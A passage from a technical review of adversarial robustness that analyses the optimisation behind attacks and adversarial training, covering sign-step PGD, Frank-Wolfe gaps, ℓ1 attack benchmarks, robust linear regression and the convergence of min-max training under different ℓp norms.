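Standard projected gradient ascent adds αg, so its steps shrink as the gradient does. If the objective is concave and smooth, the gap to the maximum after T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/T. If it is concave but not smooth, suitable step sizes still give a rate of 1/√T. The ℓ2 version of PGD keeps the gradient's direction and changes only the step length. The ℓ∞ version also changes the direction, because every coordinate with a non-zero partial derivative moves by α, regardless of the derivative's size.

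*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the sign step as a gradient step with a separate step size for each coordinate, α/|g_i|, where g_i is the slope of the loss in coordinate i. These step sizes grow without limit as the slopes approach zero, which the usual convergence proofs don't allow for. For example, if the loss is −(δ − 0.3)² and α = 0.25, sign steps from δ = 0 go to 0.25, then 0.5, and alternate between those two values forever. Ordinary gradient steps with the same α halve the distance to the maximum at 0.3 each time.

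Smaller steps fix that example, but they don't work for every concave loss. One counterexample is −|δ_1 − δ_2| − ½|δ_1 + δ_2|, which has its maximum of 0 at the origin. Away from the kinks, the slopes in δ_1 and δ_2 always have opposite signs, so a sign step raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving δ_1 + δ_2 unchanged. An attack that starts at (0.5, 0) with small steps therefore can't raise the loss above −0.25, whatever the schedule of step sizes, unless it lands exactly on the kink δ_1 = δ_2. Tao and colleagues cite published counterexamples of this kind and note that sign steps can converge under stronger assumptions, such as smoothness.

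Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, study iterated FGSM, which is ℓ∞ PGD without the random start. They let the step size α go to zero while keeping the total path length, the number of steps times α, fixed. If the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, the iterates approach a continuous curve, at least along a subsequence of step sizes. No coordinate on this curve moves faster than speed 1, and at almost every moment the loss rises as fast as that speed limit and the perturbation budget allow. For the loss −(δ − 0.3)², the curve runs from 0 to 0.3 at constant speed and stops there.

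The proof relies on the fact that a sign step followed by clipping maximises the linearised loss over the overlap of two cubes, the budget and the cube of radius α around the current perturbation. This holds because each coordinate has its own limits, and it fails for ℓ2. Suppose the budget is the unit disc, the current perturbation is (1, 0) and the gradient points along (1, 1). A step of length 0.1 followed by rescaling moves the perturbation 0.066 radians around the circle, but the best allowed point within distance 0.1 is 0.1 radians around. For norms other than ℓ∞, Weigand and colleagues therefore prove convergence to the curve only while the total path length is at most ε, when no iterate can leave the ball and the projection changes nothing.

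The theorem does not rule out different limits for different subsequences. For p = 1 and p = ∞, the curve need not be unique, for the same reason that the one-step change need not be. The theorem also gives no convergence rate and assumes a smoothness that ReLU networks lack. Even if the loss always increases along the path, the path can still end at a local maximum well below the worst case.

Tao and colleagues respond to the sign problem by changing the algorithm. Their attack, AdaMI, modifies MI-FGSM, a sign attack that follows momentum (a decaying sum of past gradients) in place of the current gradient. AdaMI divides each coordinate of the momentum by the square root of a running average of its past squares, and it shrinks the step size like 1/√t. For a concave loss with bounded gradients under an ℓ∞ budget, they prove that the loss at the average of the first T iterates falls short of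 the maximum by at most an amount of order

(1/T) Σ_i ‖m_i‖_2,

where m_i lists the values of the i-th momentum coordinate over the T steps. Each ‖m_i‖_2 grows at most like √T, so the bound falls like 1/√T.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the loss is concave. Tao and colleagues justify this by arguing that the budget is small and that a successful attack raises the loss. But a small budget makes a smooth loss nearly linear, not necessarily concave. For example, δ² is convex on every interval around zero, however short. In addition, the theorem covers only the average iterate, while the algorithm returns the last one.

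Their experiments mostly measure transfer, meaning how often a change computed on one network fools another. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, MI-FGSM and AdaMI both fooled the attacked network, a ResNet-34, every time. On an Inception-v3 network that neither attack had used, MI-FGSM succeeded 36.8% of the time and AdaMI 38.4%. This modest gain is weak evidence of how close either attack comes to the inner maximum. Their plots of the loss during the attack are more relevant, and show it climbing faster with AdaMI than with MI-FGSM.

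### The Frank-Wolfe method and its gap

The Frank-Wolfe method avoids projection. At the current change δ, it computes the gradient g and the linear maximiser s over the ℓp ball of radius ε, which is the one-step change from the previous section. It then moves towards s, to (1 − γ)δ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1. The ball is convex, so every point between δ and s is allowed. Besides the gradient, the method needs only the closed formula for s, and it works the same way for every p. Under ℓ∞, its first step is FGSM if it starts from δ = 0 with γ = 1.

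Each step also yields a measure of progress, the Frank-Wolfe gap. It is the most that the linearised loss could still rise:

G(δ) = max over ‖δ′‖_p ≤ ε of g·(δ′ − δ) = ε‖g‖_q − g·δ.

The second equality again follows from Hölder's inequality, since the largest value of g·δ′ is ε‖g‖_q. The gap is never negative, because δ is itself an allowed choice of δ′. If x^0 is the unaltered input and x^k is the input after k steps, then δ = x^k − x^0 and the gap is ε‖∇L(x^k)‖_q − (x^k − x^0)·∇L(x^k). *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) derived the ℓ∞ version, with ‖∇L‖_1 in the first term, and named it the first-order stationary condition (FOSC).

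Under ℓ∞, the gap is the sum of |g_i|(ε − sign(g_i)δ_i) over all coordinates, so its terms show which coordinates have unused budget. With g = (4, −3, 1), ε = 1 and δ = (1, −1, 0.5), the gap is 0.5, all from the third coordinate. Under ℓ2, the gap is ε‖g‖_2(1 − cos θ) if δ lies on the boundary of the ball at an angle θ to the gradient.

A zero gap means that δ is a stationary point of the constrained problem. Either the gradient is zero, or δ maximises the linear function defined by its own gradient over the budget, which is the fixed-point form that every worst-case perturbation must have. If the loss were concave over the budget, a zero gap would also prove that δ attains the global maximum. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the shortfall from the maximum could not exceed the gap.

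There is no such guarantee for neural networks, where the gap can be zero even at the point of lowest loss, as it is for the loss δ² at δ = 0. Wang and colleagues describe a zero gap with a non-zero gradient as a local maximum on the boundary. This is right for ℓ∞ if no component of the gradient is zero, because every allowed move then lowers the loss to first order. It can fail on a round ball. For example, on the unit disc, the loss δ_1 + 2δ_2² has gradient (1, 0) and zero gap at (1, 0). The loss there is 1, but it rises along the circle to 1.52 at (0.8, 0.6).

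### Rates, and where p enters

Suppose the gradient changes by at most Λ times the Euclidean distance moved, and let D be the Euclidean diameter of the budget, the largest distance between two allowed changes. By Taylor's theorem, a Frank-Wolfe step with fraction γ raises the loss by at least

γG − γ²ΛD²/2.

For a concave loss, the shortfall is at most G. Substituting this bound into the inequality, with γ = 2/(k + 2) at step k = 0, 1, 2, …, gives a shortfall of at most 2ΛD²/(T + 2) after T steps.

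Without concavity, let γ be the smaller of 1 and G/(ΛD²). A step then gains at least G²/(2ΛD²) as long as G is at most ΛD², and at least G/2 otherwise. All the gains together cannot exceed h, the distance from the starting loss to the maximum. So once T is at least 2h/(ΛD²), the smallest gap seen in the first T steps is at most

D√(2Λh/T).

In *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (2016), Simon Lacoste-Julien proved a bound under which halving the guaranteed Frank-Wolfe gap takes four times as many steps. The bound applies to the best step so far, which may not be the last, and it guarantees only an approximately stationary point. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is much harder computationally.

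The norm enters through the diameter, which is twice the greatest Euclidean length of an allowed change:

D = 2ε·d^max(0, 1/2 − 1/p).

For the same Λ and h, the number of steps required under both bounds is roughly proportional to D², which grows with the number of pixels when p > 2. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, D² is 1 for ℓ2 and about 12 for ℓ∞. For ℓ1, the formula alone gives 576, but D² is at most 24 because pixel values are limited.

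The ball's shape, as well as its size, can affect how fast an attack converges. When 1 < p ≤ 2, the ball curves everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Faster Rates for the Frank-Wolfe Method over Strongly-Convex Sets* proves a convergence rate of 1/T² on such balls. The objective must also be smooth and strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and a network's loss rarely meets that condition.

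### What the gap looks like in practice

Wang and colleagues measured the gap on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network they had trained against ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and steps of ε/4. They ran the same attack on the test images and sorted the results into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1. As the gap shrank, accuracy fell and loss rose, both roughly linearly. They also followed 20 randomly chosen images through the attack. The gap fell steadily towards zero on all of them, but the loss levelled off at very different values for different images. A raw loss value therefore doesn't show whether an attack has finished, and the gap is a better indicator.

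The gap also distinguished training runs whose loss distributions were almost identical. Wang and colleagues trained networks against 20-step PGD with step sizes from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust networks, and the final-epoch gaps in those runs clustered closest to zero. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 40, with steps of ε/6, changed little. Twelve steps of that size in one direction are enough to cross the ε-ball from one side to the other.

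Even so, attacks during training often stopped some distance from a stationary point. Late in standard training, fewer than 30% of the gaps were below 0.1. Early in training the gaps were much smaller, but this precision did not help. When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, the share of late gaps below 0.1 rose above 35% and the final network was more robust.

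They turned this into a training method that stops attacking an image once its gap falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero during training. On the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 45.8% to 48.7%. Under the strongest attack they tried, it rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

These correlations come from networks with informative gradients. Some defences make the loss nearly flat around the inputs. Because the gap is at most 2ε‖g‖_q, every perturbation then has a small gap, including useless ones.

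### How far attacks have fallen short

The ℓ1 attacks of the late 2010s could fall far short of the worst-case perturbation. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-APGD combines the exact projection with steps of adaptive sparsity. It begins by moving a fifth of all coordinates. After every 4% of its iterations, it sets the number to move next by dividing the number of coordinates altered in the best perturbation so far by 1.5. If the number to move has barely fallen, the attack shortens its steps. Otherwise, it restarts from the best point with full-length steps. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, because the worst perturbations tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the target ball that are hard to reach from inside it.

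The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 12, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column is ℓ1-AutoAttack, which combines repeated runs of ℓ1-APGD, under two loss functions, with two other attacks.

| Network | SLIDE, 100 steps | ℓ1-APGD, 100 steps | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1-APGD | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained for ℓ2 robustness | 48.8% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
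| Trained for ℓ∞ robustness | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

On the two networks for which Croce and Hein plotted progress, 25 steps of ℓ1-APGD beat 100 steps of either SLIDE or another PGD attack. With 100 steps, ℓ1-APGD was the strongest gradient-based attack on every network except the one that obscures its gradients. On that network, Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.2%. ℓ1-APGD can also stop short of the worst case, since further runs and attacks removed another six points of accuracy in the second row. There were larger errors in published results, including a defence whose reported ℓ1 accuracy of 59.6% fell to 7.6% under ℓ1-AutoAttack.

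For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, comparison with a very different algorithm is more reassuring. Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, which needs no projection and accepts any distance that is differentiable almost everywhere. They merge the thousands of pixel limits into a single constraint because the solver is much slower when it handles each one separately. The solver stops when its estimates of stationarity and constraint violation both fall below a tolerance, usually 0.01, while PGD attacks normally stop after a fixed number of steps. When Liang and colleagues ran APGD, AutoAttack's attack family for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, beyond its default 100 steps, it often found its best perturbation after that point, and on some images even 500 steps seemed too few.

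On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, a robust network's accuracy was 80.92% against APGD, 80.87% against the general solver, and 80.77% when the perturbations found by both were combined. Under ℓ∞, it was 67.33% against APGD, 68.17% against the solver, and 67.26% against both combined. The solver took about ten times as long, which makes it impractical for training. Its results also depended heavily on the loss it maximised. Under ℓ∞, it reduced accuracy from 90.81% to only 88.71% with cross-entropy, but to 68.20% with the margin between the best wrong class and the right one.

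Two unrelated algorithms agree to within a percentage point on these networks, which makes a large undetected shortfall less likely, but both are local searches and could miss the same perturbations. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on robust accuracy, which some methods provide by computing an upper limit on the wrong class's margin over the whole budget. These methods underestimate robust accuracy and attacks overestimate it, as Liang and colleagues point out, so the true figure lies between the two.

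## When is training guaranteed to reach the robust optimum?

For a linear model, the dual norm gives the inner maximum exactly, so training provably approaches the robust optimum under every ℓp norm, provided that the loss is convex in the weights and each update uses a worst-case input change for the current weights. For a neural network, an attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so nobody can be sure that training is responding to the worst case.

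### The robust loss of a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier predicts the sign of w·x and has loss φ(y w·x) on each example, where φ is convex and never increases. The logistic loss, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), and the hinge loss, φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), are both of this kind. An adversary can lower the signed score by at most ε‖w‖_q, and the lowest score gives the highest loss, so

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of φ(y w·(x + δ)) = φ(y w·x − ε‖w‖_q).

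Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a more general version for any convex loss of the score.

The robust loss is convex in w for every p from 1 to ∞. Every norm is convex, so the robust score y w·x − ε‖w‖_q is concave in w. The robust score at the midpoint of two weight vectors is therefore at least the average of their robust scores. Since φ never increases, the loss at the midpoint is at most φ of that average, and since φ is convex, φ of that average is at most the average of the two losses.

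Another proof of convexity doesn't use the closed form. For each fixed δ, the loss φ(y w·(x + δ)) is convex in w, and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. The robust loss on each example therefore stays convex even when pixel limits cut off part of the ball and the closed form no longer holds. Averaging over training examples preserves convexity, so every local minimum of the robust loss R(w) is global.

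### Adversarial linear regression

In regression, the adversary pushes the prediction further from y in whichever direction it is already wrong. With squared error, the robust loss on one example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖_q |y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖_q².

The extra terms resemble two standard penalties on large weights. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖_2² to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖w‖_1, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The main difference is that the coefficient on the norm in the middle term depends on how well the model fits.

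Ribeiro and colleagues identify conditions under which this difference disappears: the inputs have mean zero, the outputs are positive, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. The residuals y_i − w·x_i are then non-negative, and their average equals the average output whatever w is. The coefficient of ‖w‖_q is therefore constant, so the robust optimum is a lasso solution for some λ under ℓ∞ attack and a ridge solution for some λ under ℓ2 attack. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, the coefficients from ℓ∞ training and from the lasso were almost indistinguishable across a range of penalties.

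Adversarial training and ridge regression behave differently when the penalty is small. Take a single training example with output 1 and an input x of Euclidean length 1, under ℓ2 attack. The best w is a multiple of x, say ax, and its robust loss for a ≥ 0 is (|1 − a| + εa)². Between a = 0 and a = 1, the bracketed expression has slope ε − 1. If ε is below 1, the optimum is therefore a = 1, which fits the example exactly. If ε is above 1, the optimum jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and fits the example exactly only when λ = 0.

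Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a similar threshold exists whenever there are more weights than examples and the inputs are linearly independent. Among all weights that fit the data exactly, those with the smallest ‖w‖_q minimise the robust loss for every ε up to a positive threshold. At the other extreme, w = 0 is optimal exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Σ_i y_i x_i‖_p / Σ_i |y_i|.

With one example, both thresholds equal ‖x‖_p, the radius at which the adversary can set the input to zero. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarially trained models dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, while the error of ridge and lasso approached zero smoothly.

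Under ℓ∞ attack, the radius ε also has a practical advantage over the lasso's λ, because a suitable ε doesn't depend on the noise level. For outputs that come from a linear model plus noise e_i, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the error in predicting the noiseless outputs on the training inputs, provided ε exceeds 3‖Σ_i e_i x_i‖_∞ / Σ_i |e_i|. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so this threshold stays the same, while the matching threshold for λ doubles.

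A convex problem can still be slow to solve. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, reduce adversarial regression to a sequence of weighted ridge regressions, each of which has an explicit solution. The reduction rests on the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η), for positive a and b.

If a is the size of the residual and b is ε‖w‖_q, then for fixed η the objective is a weighted sum of squared residuals and a squared norm. A similar identity turns ‖w‖_1² into a weighted sum of the squared entries of w. The solver alternates between solving for w and updating the weights η. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* uses the same solver but adds a small constant to the denominators to prevent division by zero.

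The solver finished in under five minutes on genome data from 504 wheat lines, while the general-purpose package CVXPY did not converge in a day. ℓ∞ training with a default ε explained 35% of the variance in the trait, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

### Danskin's theorem

Training programs rarely differentiate the closed form. They compute a worst-case change δ*, hold it fixed, and take the gradient of the loss with respect to w at the altered input. If the loss L is convex and differentiable in w, Danskin's theorem implies that this gradient is a subgradient of the robust loss, whichever worst-case change is used.

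The proof takes one line. Let g be the gradient of L(w, x + δ*, y) with respect to w. For any other weights v,

max over δ of L(v, x + δ, y) ≥ L(v, x + δ*, y) ≥ L(w, x + δ*, y) + g·(v − w).

The first inequality holds because δ* is one of the adversary's options, and the second holds because L is convex in w. Since L(w, x + δ*, y) is the robust loss at w, the right-hand side is a supporting line with slope g. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller statement that the subgradients are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at all worst-case changes. So if there is only one such change, g is the ordinary gradient.

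A step against a subgradient can raise the robust loss. With x = (1.5, 0), y = 1, w = (1, 0) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the change (−1, s) is worst-case for every s between −1 and 1, because the second weight is zero. With s = 0, the altered input is (0.5, 0), and a training step increases the first weight and lowers the robust loss. With s = 1, the altered input is (0.5, 1), and a step of size t moves the weights to (1 + 0.5t, t). The robust score then falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.75t, so the robust loss rises. When there are several worst-case changes, the gradient at one of them may therefore not give a descent direction, contrary to what Mądry and colleagues state.

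A subgradient does guarantee that a short enough step brings the weights closer to the robust optimum. The convergence proof relies on this property.

### The rate, and how p enters it

Let w* be a robust optimum and let R(w) be the robust loss. In this section, D is the Euclidean distance from the starting weights to w*, and G is an upper limit on the length of any subgradient. Each step sets w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t, where g_t is a subgradient of R at w_t. Expanding the square gives

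‖w_{t+1} − w*‖_2² = ‖w_t − w*‖_2² − 2η g_t·(w_t − w*) + η²‖g_t‖_2².

Because g_t is a subgradient, g_t·(w_t − w*) is at least R(w_t) − R(w*). Therefore

2η(R(w_t) − R(w*)) ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖_2² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖_2² + η²G².

When we add these inequalities over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel and the right-hand side is at most D² + η²G²T. Dividing by 2ηT shows that the average gap is at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The step size η = D/(G√T) minimises this bound and makes it DG/√T. By convexity, the robust loss at the average w̄ of the weights w_1, …, w_T is no higher than the average of their losses, so

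R(w̄) − R(w*) ≤ DG/√T.

*Convex Optimization* (2014) gives this proof for a version in which each step also projects the weights onto a convex set containing w*, which never moves them farther from w*. Setting the step size requires knowing T in advance. Steps proportional to 1/√t avoid this but worsen the bound by a factor of ln T. No method that uses only function values and subgradients can improve on the 1/√T rate for every convex function with bounded subgradients, unless the number of steps is large relative to the dimension. With the logistic loss on robustly separable data, R has no finite minimiser, so the bound doesn't apply in this form.

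The attack norm enters through G. For a linear classifier, the subgradient on one example is φ′(y w·(x + δ*)) y(x + δ*). The slope of the logistic or hinge loss never exceeds 1 in size, so this subgradient is no longer than the altered input. If every input has Euclidean length at most B, then

G ≤ B + ε·d^max(0, 1/2 − 1/p).

The second term is the greatest Euclidean length of an allowed change. With d = 3,072, it is 0.5 for ℓ2 at a radius of 0.5 and 1.74 for ℓ∞ at a radius of 8/255. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to (DG)², so the effect of this difference depends on B. An image with every colour value at 0.5 has length 27.7. With B at that value and the same D for both norms, the ℓ∞ guarantee needs only about 9% more steps than the ℓ2 guarantee. If subtracting the average image reduced B to 10, it would need 25% more. It can need close to 12 times as many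 steps only when the inputs are much shorter than the perturbations.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make ℓ∞ training slower relative to ordinary training. If typical pixel values stay the same, the length of an image grows like √d, as does the length of an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 in every coordinate, so the change stays about 6% as long as a mid-grey image. The dimension factor matters more when B stays fixed as d grows, for example because the data have been scaled to length 1 but ε hasn't been rescaled to match.

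The bound on G can also be loose. Under ℓ∞, a classifier with k non-zero weights has a worst-case change of length ε√k, because the adversary can leave the other coordinates unchanged. With 100 non-zero weights and the usual radius, that length is 0.31 instead of 1.74. D also depends on p, since each norm has its own robust optimum, so comparing norms at equal D captures only part of the norm's effect.

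### Kinks and faster methods

At a rate of 1/√T, ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps. The rate is this slow because it allows for kinks. Away from w = 0, ‖w‖_q has kinks only under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

Faster rates usually require a loss that has no kinks and whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Under ℓ2, Charles and colleagues bound the curvature of the robust loss by a constant plus a term proportional to ε/‖w‖_2, which is large only near the origin. For p between 1 and 2, the curvature of ‖w‖_q is at most (q − 1)/‖w‖_q, so it can become large as p approaches 1. For p above 2 but finite, the curvature is infinite wherever exactly one weight is zero, even though the gradient doesn't jump there.

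In their 2024 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the kinks by moving the norm from the objective into a constraint. They add one variable s and minimise the average of

φ(y_i w·x_i − ρs), subject to ρs ≥ ε‖w‖_q,

where ρ is a positive scaling constant. Since φ never increases, a smaller s is never worse, so some optimal solution has ρs = ε‖w‖_q and the problem is equivalent to the original. For logistic regression, the new objective is smooth as well as convex. Projected gradient descent then converges at a rate of 1/T, and a version with momentum converges at 1/T². The projection has an explicit formula for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it requires sorting the weights, which takes O(d log d) time and usually adds little to the cost of a full gradient.

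This formulation also weakens the effect of the norm on the rate. With a suitable ρ, the smoothness constant depends on the data but not on ε or p. Apart from changing the optimum itself, p enters the bound only through the distance to the optimal (w, s). Starting from zero, the square of this distance is

‖w*‖_2² + (ε‖w*‖_q/ρ)² ≤ ‖w*‖_2² (1 + (ε·d^max(0, 1/2 − 1/p)/ρ)²).

If the average training image is mid-grey, ρ can be as large as 27.7. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the ℓ∞ term then adds at most 0.4% to the squared distance.

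### Convex-concave guarantees

Other theorems cover min-max problems without requiring an exact inner maximum. They assume a convex-concave objective f(w, δ), with both variables usually confined to bounded convex sets. The usual measure of progress for a pair (w̄, δ̄) is the duality gap:

max over δ of f(w̄, δ) − min over w of f(w, δ̄).

This is the total amount the two players could gain if each changed their own variable while the other's stayed fixed. It is zero exactly at a saddle point.

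Gradient descent-ascent takes a descent step in w and an ascent step in δ at the same time. Convexity in w and concavity in δ give, for every allowed w and δ,

f(w_t, δ) − f(w, δ_t) ≤ ∇_w f(w_t, δ_t)·(w_t − w) + ∇_δ f(w_t, δ_t)·(δ − δ_t).

The subgradient argument bounds the average of each term on the right, so the averages of w_t and δ_t have a duality gap of at most (D_w G_w + D_δ G_δ)/√T. Each D is the greatest distance from a player's starting point to any other allowed point, and each G is an upper bound on the length of that player's gradient. *AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2013) gives a similar bound of order ln T/√T for mirror descent, which generalises gradient descent to other measures of distance.

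Without averaging, gradient descent-ascent can diverge. If f(w, δ) = wδ and both variables are unbounded, each step of size 0.1 moves the pair about 0.5% further from the saddle point at (0, 0). The extragradient method first takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to update the original point. In the same example, each extragradient step moves the pair about 0.5% closer to the saddle point.

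*Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025) traces this idea to Korpelevich in 1976 and to Nemirovski's 2004 paper on mirror-prox, a version for other measures of distance. *Unifying mirror descent and dual averaging* (2019) lists Nemirovski's paper, whose title gives a rate of O(1/t) for smooth convex-concave problems. This is faster than the 1/√T rate of averaged gradient descent-ascent.

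None of these theorems applies directly to adversarial training, even for logistic regression, because the logistic loss is not concave in δ. The score is linear in δ, which makes the loss convex. With w = 1, x = 0 and y = 1, for example, the loss is 1.31 at δ = −1, 0.69 at δ = 0 and 0.31 at δ = 1. The losses at δ = −1 and δ = 1 average 0.81, which is more than the loss at δ = 0, so the loss cannot be concave.

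The consequences are worse for squared error. Suppose w = 1, the residual y − w·x is 0.5, and ε = 1. The adversary maximises (0.5 − δ)², which reaches 2.25 at δ = −1. Gradient ascent from any δ above 0.5 goes to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.25. The closed form avoids this problem because it eliminates δ and leaves a convex minimisation over w. The subgradient proof needs only convexity in w and an exact worst-case change, not concavity in δ.

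Some of these problems have a saddle point anyway. Suppose φ is differentiable and strictly decreasing, and w* is a finite robust optimum. Zero is then a subgradient of R at w*, so some weighted average of the gradients at worst-case changes is zero. For each example, the worst-case changes all give the same lowest score and form a convex set, so their weighted average is also a worst-case change. If each example is changed by its average, the ordinary gradient at w* is zero, so w* is a best response to those changes. The argument fails for the loss (θ − δ)², where the worst-case changes at θ = 0 are −1 and 1, but their average, 0, gives the lowest loss.

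### Alternating best responses can cycle

An alternating procedure can fail to find a saddle point even when one exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analyse a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack. The learner minimises the expected hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖_2². Given the label y, the input features are independent, and feature i has mean yμ_i. A feature is non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then move its class means to zero or past each other.

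In each round, the adversary computes the worst-case change, −yε sign(w), for the previous weights w. The learner then fully refits the classifier to the altered data. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the adversary removes or reverses the feature's relationship with the label, and refitting makes the weight zero or negative. If the weight is negative, the adversary shifts the feature in the opposite direction, and refitting makes the weight zero or positive.

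An example with a single feature shows the cycle. Suppose x is always y/2, with ε = 1 and λ = 1. Ordinary training gives w = 0.5. The adversary changes the feature to −y/2, and refitting gives w = −0.5. The adversary then changes it to 3y/2, and refitting gives w = 2/3. From then on, the weight alternates between −0.5 and 2/3. The closed-form objective, max(0, 1 − w/2 + |w|) + w²/2, has its minimum at w = 0.

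A robust equilibrium always exists in this setting. The adversary shifts every non-robust feature so that its mean is zero in both classes, and the learner's best response gives those features zero weight. The adversary then gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives all non-robust features zero weight. Minimising the closed-form loss also gives them zero weight. Their proof that alternating refits fail to converge applies to data with one feature that usually matches the label and many non-robust features whose means are below ε/2. It requires λ and the number of these non-robust features to be large enough.

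The procedure violates the requirement that each update use a worst-case change for the current weights. Under ℓ∞, the changes computed at the start of a round remain worst-case only until some weight changes sign. After that, the learner is training against a weaker attack, and the gradient it follows need not be a subgradient of the robust loss. In the single-feature example, recomputing the attack before every small step of size η brings the weight to within about 1.5η of zero and keeps it there. With steps proportional to 1/√t, the weight converges to zero.

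An experiment on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 supports this diagnosis. With ε = 64/255 and one gradient step per round, the alternating procedure and training on the closed form gave similar robust accuracy. The alternating procedure's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps per round and by almost 20 with three. More steps slightly improved training on the closed form, which accounts for the worst case at every step. Adversarial training usually takes one parameter step per attack, so this failure does not affect its standard form on linear models.

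Balcan and colleagues also tested synthetic data in which one feature matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 others predicted it weakly on their own but accurately together. The alternating procedure reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs but 0% under attack. The model trained on the closed form reached 70% in both cases and relied mainly on the one robust feature.

Keeping old adversarial examples does not ensure fast progress either. Charles and colleagues consider two opposite training points with opposite labels, each at distance γ from the origin, under ℓ2 attack. In every round, the learner may choose any linear classifier that is correct on both points and on every adversarial example so far. They prove that the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point can stay at or below m, for any m up to ε, for at least

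½ exp(c(d − 1)m²/(γ + m)²)

rounds, where c is a positive constant. The number of rounds can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension. In high dimensions, a sphere has room for exponentially many well-separated directions, and the adversarial examples that rule out one poor classifier can leave the others available. The result describes the least favourable choice of classifier in every round, and Charles and colleagues show that gradient updates avoid the exponential delay.

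## Which robust classifier does training approach, and how fast for each p?

On robustly separable data, scaling up a separating classifier always lowers the robust loss, so the loss has no finite minimiser and the weights keep growing during training. But under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to one that depends on the attack norm. The convergence rate depends on the norm, the loss and the step sizes.

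### Why the weights never stop growing

*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) identifies the radius below which the weights keep growing. Let γ_p be the maximum over w of min_i y_i(w·x_i)/‖w‖_q, which is the greatest ℓp distance that a linear decision boundary can keep from its nearest training example. If ε is below γ_p, the robust loss has no finite minimiser. If ε is above γ_p, it has exactly one, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖_q for some λ. The results below all concern radii under γ_p.

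With a constant step size η, the weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Feng and Paudice prove that under ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent from w = 0 moves at least

(1/γ) ln(1 + ηγ²t/2)

along the best direction in t steps, where γ is the largest robust margin. With γ = 1/4 and η = 1, this is about 41 after a million steps.

### The mixed-norm direction

As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest robust scores, y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖_q, dominate the loss. Among long weight vectors of equal Euclidean length, the one with the lowest loss therefore points close to the direction with the largest robust margin. Li and colleagues call this direction a maximum mixed-norm margin classifier because it involves two norms. ‖w‖_q comes from the adversary, and the Euclidean norm, which fixes the length of w, comes from gradient descent.

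Geometrically, the mixed-norm direction points from the origin to the nearest point of a convex set, and the robust margin is the Euclidean distance to that point. To construct the set, we flip the sign of every input with label −1, then surround every input, flipped or not, with an ℓp ball of radius ε. The set is the convex hull of these balls, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

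Feng and Paudice's two-point dataset consists of (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with ε = 1/4. For all three standard norms, the ball around (1/2, 1/4) contains the nearest point.

| Attack norm p | Nearest point to the origin | Best direction | Angle from the first axis | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25), a corner of the diamond | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 0.354 |
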